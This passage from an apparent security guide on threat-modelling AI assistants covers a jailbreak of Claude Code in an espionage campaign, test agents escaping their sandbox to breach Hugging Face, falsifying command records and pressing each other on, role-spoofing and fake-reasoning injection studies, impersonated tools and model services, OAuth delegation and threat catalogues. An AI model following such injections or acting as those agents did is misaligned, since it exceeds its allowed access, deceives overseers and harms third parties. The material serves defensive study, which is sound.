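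In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level. On 1 September it decided that Astra was its first model to do so. Astra had a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

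OpenAI responded by limiting what most customers can do with the model. It reserved advanced security work for a small group of testers and planned to extend it to defenders through its Daybreak Blue access programme. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers, including classifiers and the review of suspicious accounts, must catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk.

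Anthropic has also restricted security work. According to Help Net Security, the company reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8, and plans to give verified professionals broader access to the newer one. Attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, which makes misuse hard to identify from the request. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model tested, and refused malicious ones least often. Verification adds information about who the user is, but it doesn't prevent misuse by a verified professional who turns out to resemble the Dishonest Manager.

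These safeguards also create a risk for deployers. OpenAI has warned that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), people using ChatGPT may be able to review a flagged action, but a task sent through the API will stop. Fabrikam's assistant would use the API, so its threat model should include the chance that a safeguard halts an honest manager's work.

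### The GTG-1002 campaign

Thresholds are predictions about what attackers could do with a model. Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* documents an actual case. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed that a group it labelled GTG-1002 was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and said a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

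The operators connected Claude to ordinary security tools and had it survey networks, look for weaknesses, test stolen credentials and sort through the data it collected. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. To get past the model's training, the operators lied about their identity, claiming to work for a legitimate security firm, and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

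This was the first kind of misuse, in which a user turns the model against other people, and a jailbreak made it possible. The group had working accounts, and its victims were outside Anthropic's systems. Only Anthropic could see the requests behind all thirty attacks. It closed the accounts and notified affected organisations.

Outside researchers doubted how much of this was new. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said that the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Anthropic gave the sceptics some support by acknowledging in its report that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work. Anthropic also published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other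 defenders check its account against their own records.

The percentage is also a weak measure of how much the model mattered, because choosing the targets takes a small share of the hours but may be the most important part of the job. The broader doubt about whether models can carry out a long intrusion with little human direction was weakened in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents carried one out without anyone asking them to.

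### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that its customers' models have. It intended the agents to work without access to the internet or to one another.

Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software service, and then reached the internet through it. There they found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had exposed by mistake. Between 11 and 13 July they used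 these credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to break into parts of its production systems. They obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of private data.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI*, 2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

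OpenAI and METR disagree somewhat about the motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions online, a case of "reward hacking", in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board. The agents believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

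METR's account deserves weight because its investigators read the agents' reasoning and took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted free use of its models. However, three people spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact their report. They also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse some 1,300 very long transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

Early coverage made the agents sound more innocent than the evidence now suggests. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI didn't know it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said it "wasn't trying to break things". Reports that OpenAI and METR published a month later show that some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. That doesn't require malice, but it does mean that ignorance can't excuse those agents. OpenAI quotes one agent reasoning that its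 actions are "arguably unauthorized" and then continuing because of its goal.

People had chances to stop it. OpenAI acknowledges that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and decided to let it continue. In early July the company found that agents had gained administrator rights over the shared service. It repaired the service and resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

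### The agent as a threat actor

None of the four kinds of misuse fits this incident. No customer had a forbidden purpose, no one stole a key to OpenAI's models, and no outsider planted instructions. Microsoft's category of accidental misuse covers people who trust a system too much, which might describe OpenAI's staff but not what the agents did.

STRIDE, on the other hand, describes their actions quite well, although it has no name for who carried them out. They signed in with other people's credentials (spoofing), gained rights that nobody had given them (elevation of privilege) and copied private data (information disclosure). They also tried to disguise their own records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained places where an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command, all on a small scale. Falsifying records in this way is tampering,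 and it makes repudiation possible.

The question was easier for Hugging Face. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face detected an attack by an autonomous agent and reported it to law enforcement before it knew whose agent it was. To the victim, this was an outside intruder, whatever had started it. OpenAI's problem was more like an insider threat, since it had supplied the agents' computers and some of their initial credentials.

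Providers have begun to include unauthorised actions by the model itself in their threat models. OpenAI lists two ways that Astra could cause severe cyber harm. A malicious person might use it, or it might take unauthorised actions with no malicious user present. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a comparable entry, separate from its entries on weapons. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic applies this entry to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, also has an entry for "rogue agents".

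nccdavid based the case for doing this mainly on prompt injection. The July incident adds a reason that holds even when every input is clean. OpenAI now tells organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated intrusion needs continuous human direction. It also found that agents can steer each other. According to OpenAI, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This resembles an indirect injection, except that the text came from another agent with the same kind of task.

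A team also cannot count on agents to report one another. According to Platformer, METR searched the transcripts and found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

It is much less clear how often agents behave like this in normal use. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, but that count doesn't give a rate. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which an agent could attack the surrounding system instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra's result makes a repeat of July seem less likely, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence about failures it hasn't seen.

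Calling software a threat actor could draw attention away from the people who switched off the safeguards and let the tests continue. A team can avoid this by writing the entry in Microsoft's format and naming someone responsible for it. For Fabrikam, the entry might read, "An agent that can't finish its task and holds credentials for the sales database and the mail system uses them outside that task and discloses customers' data." The person responsible is whoever at Fabrikam decides which credentials the agent holds.

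## Who or what can be impersonated in an AI system?

OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly by signing in with other people's credentials, an old kind of impersonation that can work on any computer system. Language-model applications allow further kinds of impersonation because the model also has to identify who wrote each part of its context window, and it can get that wrong even when every password and key is valid. An attacker can pose as a user, a message inside the context window, a tool, another agent, or the model service itself. An AI system can also pose as a person.

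### Proof and claim

A credential is something a program can check, such as a password or an access token. An access token is a piece of data that an identity service issues and usually signs (it is unrelated to the word fragments, also called tokens, that language models process). If the signature is wrong, the server rejects the request, however convincing the sender is.

An identity claimed in text has no such check. The GTG-1002 operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm, and nothing in the conversation could confirm it. A Fabrikam manager could likewise type that she is the finance director and ask for sales figures from every region. If Fabrikam relies on the model to decide who may see what, she may get them. It is safer to take her identity from her login. Fabrikam's code can attach the logged-in account to each database query, and the database will then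 return only her own region's sales, whatever she types.

An outsider can also impersonate a user by signing in to her account. He may have tricked her into giving up her password, or copied the session cookie that keeps her browser signed in. This is ordinary account theft, but an assistant with access to her mailbox helps the thief find valuable information faster, because he can ask for every message that mentions a bank account instead of searching by hand.

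Email is a less reliable way to identify someone. An outsider can put the sales director's name in the sender field, and the model has only that name to identify the sender by. Many organisations sign their outgoing mail, and Fabrikam's mail server can check the signature. If the assistant takes instructions by email, the server has to do this before the model reads the message.

### Text posing as a message from the user

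Applications label each message in the context window with a role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user", "assistant" for the model's own replies, and "tool" for results. Providers train models to give some roles more weight than others, so an attacker can benefit from making text appear to have a different role. A user might paste in a fake tool result that confirms she is the finance director. More dangerously, a stranger's email might contain text that looks like a new request from the manager who is reading it.

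*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, October 2026) studies that second attack and defines role spoofing as gaining unauthorised control over a model by impersonating the user. The paper is useful because it separates this failure from the broader question of whether a model will do something harmful.

In principle, a model could identify the sender of any passage in its input. The application joins all the messages into one stream and starts each one with a special marker and a word for its role. Only the application's software can produce a real marker. If an attacker types the same characters into a web page, the software breaks them into ordinary text. The model could therefore find the last real marker before a passage and read the role after it. Edelman and colleagues prove that a network with only two layers could follow this rule.

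The tested models don't follow it reliably. In the attack, a tool result contains imitation markers and a forged continuation of the conversation. At Fabrikam, a stranger's email might seem to end halfway down, followed by a summary that looks like the assistant's work and a forged message in which the manager asks the assistant to send the customer list to an outside address.

Edelman and colleagues ran their first experiment in AgentDojo, a published test environment in which agents do simulated office work. For each model, they drew more than a hundred random pairs of one user task and one attacker task. Models refuse some of the attacker's tasks no matter who asks, so the researchers also had the real user request them. The ratio between the two compliance rates measures how nearly a model treats a forged request as a real one.

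| Model | Ratio | Did the attacker's task when the request was forged | Did it when the real user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

The ratio above 100% for Opus 5 is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the model follows forged requests more often than real ones. Opus 5 carried out fewer of the attacker's tasks than most of the other models, but only because it also refused most of them when they came from the user. Its caution about harmful requests would not protect Fabrikam if the forged request were routine.

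The second experiment tested routine requests. Claude Opus 5 wrote 24 tasks involving bank accounts, calendars, documents, email and heating controls, and any task could serve as the user's or the attacker's. Attacks succeeded at least 98.5% of the time against five of the six models. The rate was lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5%, though the AgentDojo results suggest that its resistance depends on the setting.

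These figures assume that the attacker can insert any characters into a tool result, but many applications alter quotation marks and line breaks in outside text, which can spoil an imitation marker. Formatting alone is still a poor defence. When Edelman and colleagues used AgentDojo's usual formatting, the attack worked on GPT-5.4 (a ratio of 86.6%) but not on Opus 5. When they switched to JSON, another common format, and altered the quotation marks and line breaks in the attack, it worked on both models, with ratios of about 83%.

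### Why models get the sender wrong

An attacker can even impersonate the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models infer the source of a passage from its style. They wrote fake reasoning that imitated a model's private notes and put it into user prompts and tool results. Leading models mistook it for their own thoughts, and the attack succeeded 60% of the time, compared with close to zero without the fake reasoning. The degree of confusion, measured inside the model before it produced any output, also predicted whether an attack would work.

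If this is right, many ordinary prompt injections are a kind of spoofing, because a command on a web page works by sounding like the user, even when its author didn't try to imitate the user. Injection and spoofing are still worth separating in a threat model, since a stolen password needs a different fix from a forged message, but the two overlap heavily inside the context window.

Edelman and colleagues think style is only part of the explanation. A model can also rely on structure, meaning anything that looks like a marker and a role word, real or fake. In ordinary training conversations, the style, the apparent structure and the real markers all indicate the same role, so a model can do well in training by relying on any of them. This causes errors only when an attacker makes them conflict.

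To see which cues models use, researchers hid a passage in a conversation and asked models whether it came from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong when only the style was misleading, but fake markers misled it. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading style than with fake markers. Because the results changed with the wording of the question, they are better evidence that models rely on a mixture of cues than that any one model relies on a particular cue.

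Training a model to detect one type of forgery did little to help it detect the other. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, at first got every forged passage wrong. Edelman and colleagues trained one copy on forgeries of style. It then identified every new forgery of that type, but still got none right when the attacker imitated Qwen's own markers. Training another copy on fake markers had the opposite result. A provider could train against both types, and the researchers accept that future models may resist every attack in their paper. But they worry that a model trained on known forgeries may still lack the simple rule that would stop new ones.

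### Detecting a forged role

The application always knows where each message really came from. If it could also find out which source the model attributes a passage to, any mismatch would expose a forgery. Edelman and colleagues first asked the model where each passage came from, and this caught every forgery in the test. When they added a sentence to the attack telling the model to attribute everything to a tool, detection fell to 25% on Qwen3.5-27B and to zero on Gemma 4 31B.

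Their better method uses a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity whether each fragment of text belongs to a tool result, without prompting the model for an answer. The researchers trained it on conversations full of random fragments so that it couldn't learn to rely on style. The system flags a real tool result if the probe classifies any part of it as coming from someone else. On the same two models, the probes could catch more than 99% of the forgeries that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts, with no false alarms on the clean test messages.

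That is a strong result for a method that needs little computation, but the probe can only detect role spoofing. It would miss an attack on a context-dependent task, such as following a project's configuration file, because the agent may correctly recognize the attacker's instructions as a tool result and still follow them. A probe also needs access to the model's internal activity. Fabrikam calls its model over the internet, so only the provider could install one.

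### False tools, agents and model services

AI agents commonly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) describes as letting models "discover, access, and interact with" tools, data and services. An impostor can exploit the discovery step by setting up a tool server with nearly the same name as a popular accounting tool and copying that tool's description word for word.

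If Fabrikam's agent connects to the false server, the attacker receives whatever data the agent sends with each call, and may also receive the agent's access token. The attacker can also inject text into the results. A careful attacker would pass each request on to the real tool and return the right answer so that nobody at Fabrikam would notice.

The usual web certificate wouldn't help much here, because it proves that a server controls its own web address, and the impostor controls his. Fabrikam needs a list of approved servers' exact addresses, enforced by ordinary code. If the model chooses a server by its description, it is relying on a claim in text.

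Attackers can also impersonate other agents. A message that begins "this is the finance agent" doesn't establish who sent it, even on an internal channel, unless the software that delivers it checks a credential. Without that check, an attacker with write access to the channel could give orders in the finance agent's name.

An attacker can also impersonate the model's provider. An application finds its model at a web address, which developers usually keep in a settings file. Someone who changes that address, or offers developers cheap access to a well-known model through his own service, receives the whole context window with every request. At Fabrikam this would include the system prompt, customers' emails and the results of database queries. He can forward everything to the real model, so the answers look normal while he collects the prompts. Fake chatbot apps collect individuals' prompts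 in the same way.

The replies from a false model service may be the greater danger. Fabrikam's code runs the tool calls it receives from the model, so a false service could return a request to export the customer list, and the code would carry it out under Fabrikam's account without any prompt injection. Asking the service which model it is won't reveal the impersonation, since any model can produce "I am Claude". Fabrikam has to control who can edit the service's address and check that the server it connects to really holds that address.

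### AI systems posing as people

Some telephone services identify callers by voice. The system measures features of the caller's speech, compares them with a stored sample and accepts anyone who is similar enough. An attacker with a recording of Fabrikam's sales director, perhaps from a conference talk, can use a speech model to produce new sentences in her voice. These can pass the check because the speech model is built to produce a close match. She can't keep her voice secret or change it after an attack, as she could with a password.

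This is much like role spoofing, where text that sounds like the user passes as text from the user. SpruceID, which works on digital identity, similarly compares prompt injection to "presentation attacks", in which someone shows a biometric system a photograph or plays it a recording.

People who recognise a colleague's voice can make the same mistake. Confirming new bank details by telephone, for instance, protects a customer only if she rings a number she already had, because a familiar voice on an incoming call is weak evidence of who is calling.

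An AI system can also invent people. In its *Incident Report* of August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that an agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer.

Far more often, an AI system poses as a person with that person's consent. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the same month, it has quickly become common for users to share their passwords with agents. An online shop or a bank may then be unable to tell the agent from the customer. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

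### Acting for a user without posing as her

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person give an application limited access to her accounts without handing over her password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends OAuth to cases where one program needs to call another on a user's behalf, and it distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the service that receives the request sees only the user. In delegation, the calling program keeps its own identity, and the service sees that it is acting for the user.

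At Fabrikam, delegation could work like this:

1. A manager signs in, and the identity service issues an access token that represents her.
2. She asks the assistant for last week's sales. The agent sends her token to the identity service, together with a second token that represents the agent. It specifies which service it wants to call (the "audience") and what it wants to do there (the "scope"). Here that means the sales database, and reading only.
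3. The identity service validates both tokens and checks whether this agent may act for this manager. Her token can include an entry that identifies who may.
4. It issues a new token with the manager as the subject and the agent as the "actor". The token works only at the sales database, only for reading, and only for a short time. One example in the standard expires after 60 seconds.
5. The agent presents this token. The database checks it, applies the manager's own limits and records both names.

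If the agent leaves out its own token at step 2, the result can only be impersonation, and the new token will identify only the manager to the database. Cancelling her original token doesn't automatically cancel tokens that the agent has already obtained with it, which is a good reason to keep them short-lived.

Many agents use a single key with broad access for all users. Sharing a key is the quickest way to get a prototype running, and it changes both what an intruder can reach and what investigators can find out later.

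| | Delegated token | One shared key |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Sales records that this manager may read | Everything the key opens, for all managers |
| Duration | A minute or so | Until someone replaces the key |
| If a thief copies it | It works at one database until it expires | It works wherever Fabrikam's services accept it |
| Audit trail | This manager, through the sales assistant | The assistant's account |

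NIST points out that a fixed key doesn't prove identity, since anyone who has it can use it, and that people often leave keys in settings files and logs. Most access tokens share part of this weakness, because whoever holds one can present it. NIST recommends tying a token to a secret that only the rightful agent has, so that a copied token is useless by itself.

The difference in the audit trail matters after something goes wrong. Suppose somebody exports the customer list while fifty managers are using the assistant. With a shared key, the database log shows only that the assistant did it, and Fabrikam must try to match the time of the export against other records. With delegated tokens, the log identifies the manager whose session the assistant was using.

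In a third arrangement, the agent runs on a manager's laptop under her own account, so the log records every action it takes as hers. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation. The manager can't prove that the agent acted without her, and she can also blame it for things she did herself.

### A hijacked agent still has valid credentials

Better delegation tokens cannot stop an injected instruction from using access that a user has legitimately given to an agent. Suppose a manager signs in and asks an AI agent to deal with her morning's email. One message contains an injection that makes the agent look up the customer list. The agent requests a token for the sales database, and the identity service issues one because the manager and the agent are both genuine and she has allowed it to act for her. The database accepts the token for the same reasons. Authentication works correctly at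 every step, but the stranger who wrote the email still gets what he wanted from the database.

This is another example of the confused deputy problem. The credentials show which program made the request and whose authority it used, but not which sentence in the context window led to it. The log will show the manager and the assistant but not the stranger. Enterprise Security Tech describes compromised agents that approve payments or alter contracts while looking legitimate in audit logs.

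Delegation still limits the damage. The stranger can reach only what this manager can read, and if the agent can't get a token for sending mail outside the company, he has to find another way to get the list out. The short lifetime of tokens protects against someone who copies one, but a hijacked agent can request another while the manager remains signed in.

To attribute the export correctly, Fabrikam would also need a record of what the agent had read beforehand. One aim of Booth and colleagues' project is to track where prompts and data came from so that the system can take their source into account before it acts. Requiring the manager to approve each action would add a human decision to the record. But NIST warns that people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them, in which case her approval would be weak evidence that she intended the action.

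### Agent identity in 2026

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began its main effort on this subject in February with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues. The paper proposed applying existing standards to agents so that an organisation could tell agents from people, limit what each agent may do, connect its actions to a user and keep reliable logs. The initial plan covered agents inside organisations but not agents from untrusted sources, which are harder to identify because the organisation doesn't control how they were set up.

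The paper drew more than 600 responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. On 27 October, it published ten design principles for agent identity, which now also cover consumer uses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles would give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, revocable access and a record that it can't alter. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST addresses the confused deputy problem with delegation, minimal access, and fixed rules outside the model that decide access.

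NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't yet meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, but the work is at an early stage. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments to help decide what the project should cover. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.)

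Some of the gaps are in OAuth itself. RFC 8693 lets a token list a chain of actors, as when a manager's assistant calls a research agent that calls a database. But when the database decides whether to grant access, it may consider only the user and the latest actor. The earlier actors are listed for information. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking such a chain from one exchange to the next. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that different kinds of token don't represent the acting agent consistently, and proposes separate entries for the application, the person who gave permission and the agent using it. Both are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and either could change or lapse. Until companies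 agree on something like them, logs that span several companies' agents may not show whom the agents were acting for.

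## How do the published threat catalogues classify these threats?

Security teams usually name threats using public catalogues, so that colleagues, customers and auditors know what a finding refers to. The catalogues classify prompt injection, misuse and spoofing differently, mainly because they use different criteria. Some group threats by the security property that an attack violates, while others group them by the attacker's objective or method, the risk to an application, or the part of the system involved.

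A single attack on Fabrikam illustrates the differences. A stranger emails a manager from his own address and hides text in the message. When she asks the assistant to summarise her mail, the hidden text makes it search her files for contracts and send them to the stranger. He has not forged anything or signed in to anyone else's account. The EchoLeak attack also used hidden text to get private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

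### STRIDE: the violated property

People who use STRIDE disagree about which of its six classes prompt injection belongs to. Sophos, a security company, applied STRIDE to AI systems while OWASP was still drafting its first list of language-model risks. Its article puts prompt injection under spoofing and tampering in a table, but under spoofing and information disclosure in the text. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) puts indirect injection under elevation of privilege. Together, the two publications use four of the six classes.

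Each answer fits some part of the email attack. The stranger's text changes what the model receives, which resembles tampering, although Fabrikam's own software put the text there as designed. The model treats the text as coming from the manager, which resembles spoofing. The stranger then exploits the manager's access to the files, which is elevation of privilege, and the contracts leave the company, which is information disclosure.

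Hernan and colleagues advised teams not to worry much about such overlaps, but here the choice of category can lead a team to the wrong fix. The usual remedy for spoofing is better authentication, which would not help Fabrikam because the stranger's address is genuine. If the team files the attack under elevation of privilege, it is more likely to ask why an assistant that is reading a stranger's email can also search files and send mail.

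STRIDE allows more than one classification for the same attack. Fabrikam can write one entry for elevation of privilege at the assistant and another for information disclosure on the arrow that carries outgoing mail. If the stranger had also forged the sales director's address, the team would add a third entry for spoofing.

### STRIDE-AI: new meanings for the old classes

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz think STRIDE was designed for predictable software and does not cover the ways machine-learning systems fail. They keep its six category names but give each a new meaning.

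| STRIDE class | New meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A service offers free access to GPT-4 and records the private code that users send it |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | An attacker plants triggers in training data that later cause wrong classifications |
| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Someone turns off the logs, so nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
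| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated questions to a medical model reconstruct patients' data |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | An attacker sends inputs designed to use as much energy and time as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A jailbreak makes a model produce content that its safety training forbids |

The new meanings point to threats that an ordinary security team might miss, but most are narrower than the old ones. Fabrikam's contracts were in a file store, not in the model's training data, so their theft isn't model inversion. A forged email from the sales director isn't model impersonation either. Ordinary STRIDE covers both. A team would do better to keep the original meanings and add the new ones.

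"Alignment bypass" also blurs the line between injection and jailbreaking. The stranger can get the contracts without any failure of the model's safety training.

To use the framework, a team draws a diagram of how data flows from input to output and marks "probabilistic trust boundaries" on it. The team then goes through the six classes at each boundary, builds attack trees and chooses defences according to risk. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried this on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read emails from its customers. The chatbot used Llama-3-8b, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. They identified the context window as a critical weak point because untrusted emails ended up in it.

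They then wrote 50 attack prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each prompt three times. They counted an attack as successful if the model strayed from its assigned task, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers judged the responses and settled disagreements by discussion. After the first round, the researchers stripped markup from retrieved documents, placed each email between tags that identified it as an email, and repeated the test.

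| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 10% |
| Instructions split across parts of an email | 90% | 20% |
| Manipulation of the context | 80% | 15% |
| Role-play | 85% | 20% |
| Indirect injection in retrieved documents | 75% | 10% |
| Overall | 80% | 15% |

In one attack, a complaint about an order contained a fake system message with instructions to make the angry customer an administrator and print the user database. The model replied that it had done so and listed names and passwords. The paper doesn't describe any tool that could have changed a user's rights or read a database, so the model may have made up the whole reply. With the tags in place, the model treated the message as ordinary text.

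The percentages can't be exact, because ten prompts run three times make 30 attempts, and 75% of 30 is 22.5. The figures of 85% and 15% have the same problem, so the researchers probably rounded to the nearest five. The fall in direct jailbreaks, typed by the user, from 70% to 10% is also hard to explain, because both changes the researchers describe affect retrieved documents and emails. Either they changed something else in the system prompt or the result depends on details they left out.

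The paper also doesn't report testing new attacks designed to get round the tags, as a real attacker would do next. It acknowledges that the tests covered a single model in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and that the risk scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement.

Even an exact result would support the tags more than the six redefined classes. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz say their threat model correctly predicted that indirect injection would be a critical risk, but their paper cites Greshake and colleagues, who had demonstrated the attack in 2023. A fairer test would give some teams ordinary STRIDE and others STRIDE-AI, and compare the threats they found.

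### NIST: the attacker's objective

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, describes an attack along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's objective, access and knowledge. Its index groups attacks mainly by objective, which may be to make a system unavailable (NISTAML.01), corrupt what it does (NISTAML.02) or extract private information (NISTAML.03).

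The index lists a fourth attacker objective, misuse (NISTAML.04), for generative systems but not for predictive ones, such as a program that recognises road signs. This makes sense because a criminal can use a model that writes whatever he asks, but would have little use for a road-sign classifier. A fifth heading, supply chain attacks (NISTAML.05), describes a route into the system and isn't really an objective.

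Each attack also has its own number, which can appear under several objectives. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015 and appears under availability, integrity and privacy. The email attack on Fabrikam is therefore NISTAML.015 under NISTAML.03. If the stranger had used his hidden text to stop the assistant from working, the attack would keep its number but fall under NISTAML.01. This numbering cleanly separates a technique from its purpose, and STRIDE has no equivalent.

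The general entry for prompt injection, NISTAML.018, appears under the same three objectives and under misuse. It is the only attack listed under misuse, so it evidently includes jailbreaks. If someone asks for a phishing email and gets one without any trick, the catalogue covers the objective but lists no matching attack.

The index doesn't list indirect injection under misuse, presumably because people who plant text in web pages and emails usually want data or some action from the system. But a planted instruction could also lead to misuse, for example by making an assistant write fraudulent letters to everyone in its user's address book. A team would have to file that attack under integrity or use the general entry for prompt injection.

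NIST's catalogue has no entry for spoofing. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, so they leave out stolen passwords, which work on any computer. The role spoofing that Edelman and colleagues studied does exploit the way models learn, but in NIST's index it would fall under prompt injection. The catalogue also excludes failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, so it doesn't cover the manager who trusts a wrong sales total.

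### MITRE ATLAS: the attacker's method

MITRE, which runs the CWE list of software weaknesses, also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of how attackers operate against AI systems. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary intrusions, ATLAS classifies attacks by tactic and technique. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one step, such as getting data out, and a technique is the method used to achieve it. ATLAS also includes case studies of how attackers combined techniques in particular incidents.

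In ATLAS, the email attack is a sequence of several entries. The stranger uses prompt injection to direct the assistant, has it collect the contracts, and then has it send them out by email. Defenders can look for a step at which to interrupt the attack, as they can with the seven-stage scheme of Brodt and colleagues. Spoofing fits as one of the earlier steps, since an attacker usually impersonates someone to gain access to something else.

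ATLAS is less suited to misuse. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as covering adversaries who target AI-enabled systems. That includes a thief who steals Fabrikam's model key, but a customer who has a chatbot write phishing emails is mostly targeting the recipients.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter report that a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now publishes a new release every month, so a team that cites ATLAS should record which release it used. Users can filter techniques by maturity to separate emerging threats from established ones.

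The project has also begun to turn entries into attack scenarios that teams can practise. The first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with code that lets a team choose which model to attack. In May, MITRE was still planning to release the code publicly.

### OWASP: risks to an application

OWASP publishes two lists, one for applications that use language models and one for agents. OWASP (2026) released the third edition of the language model list in August. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the agentic list's ten entries in December 2025. OWASP numbers each list separately, so entries in the same row of the table below don't necessarily correspond.

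| Rank | Language-model applications, 2026 | Agentic applications, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLM01 Prompt injection | ASI01 Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | ASI02 Tool misuse |
| 3 | LLM03 Excessive agency | ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | LLM04 Supply chain risks | ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | LLM05 Data and model poisoning | ASI05 Unexpected code execution |
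| 6 | LLM06 Unbounded consumption | ASI06 Memory and context poisoning |
| 7 | LLM07 Misinformation | ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication |
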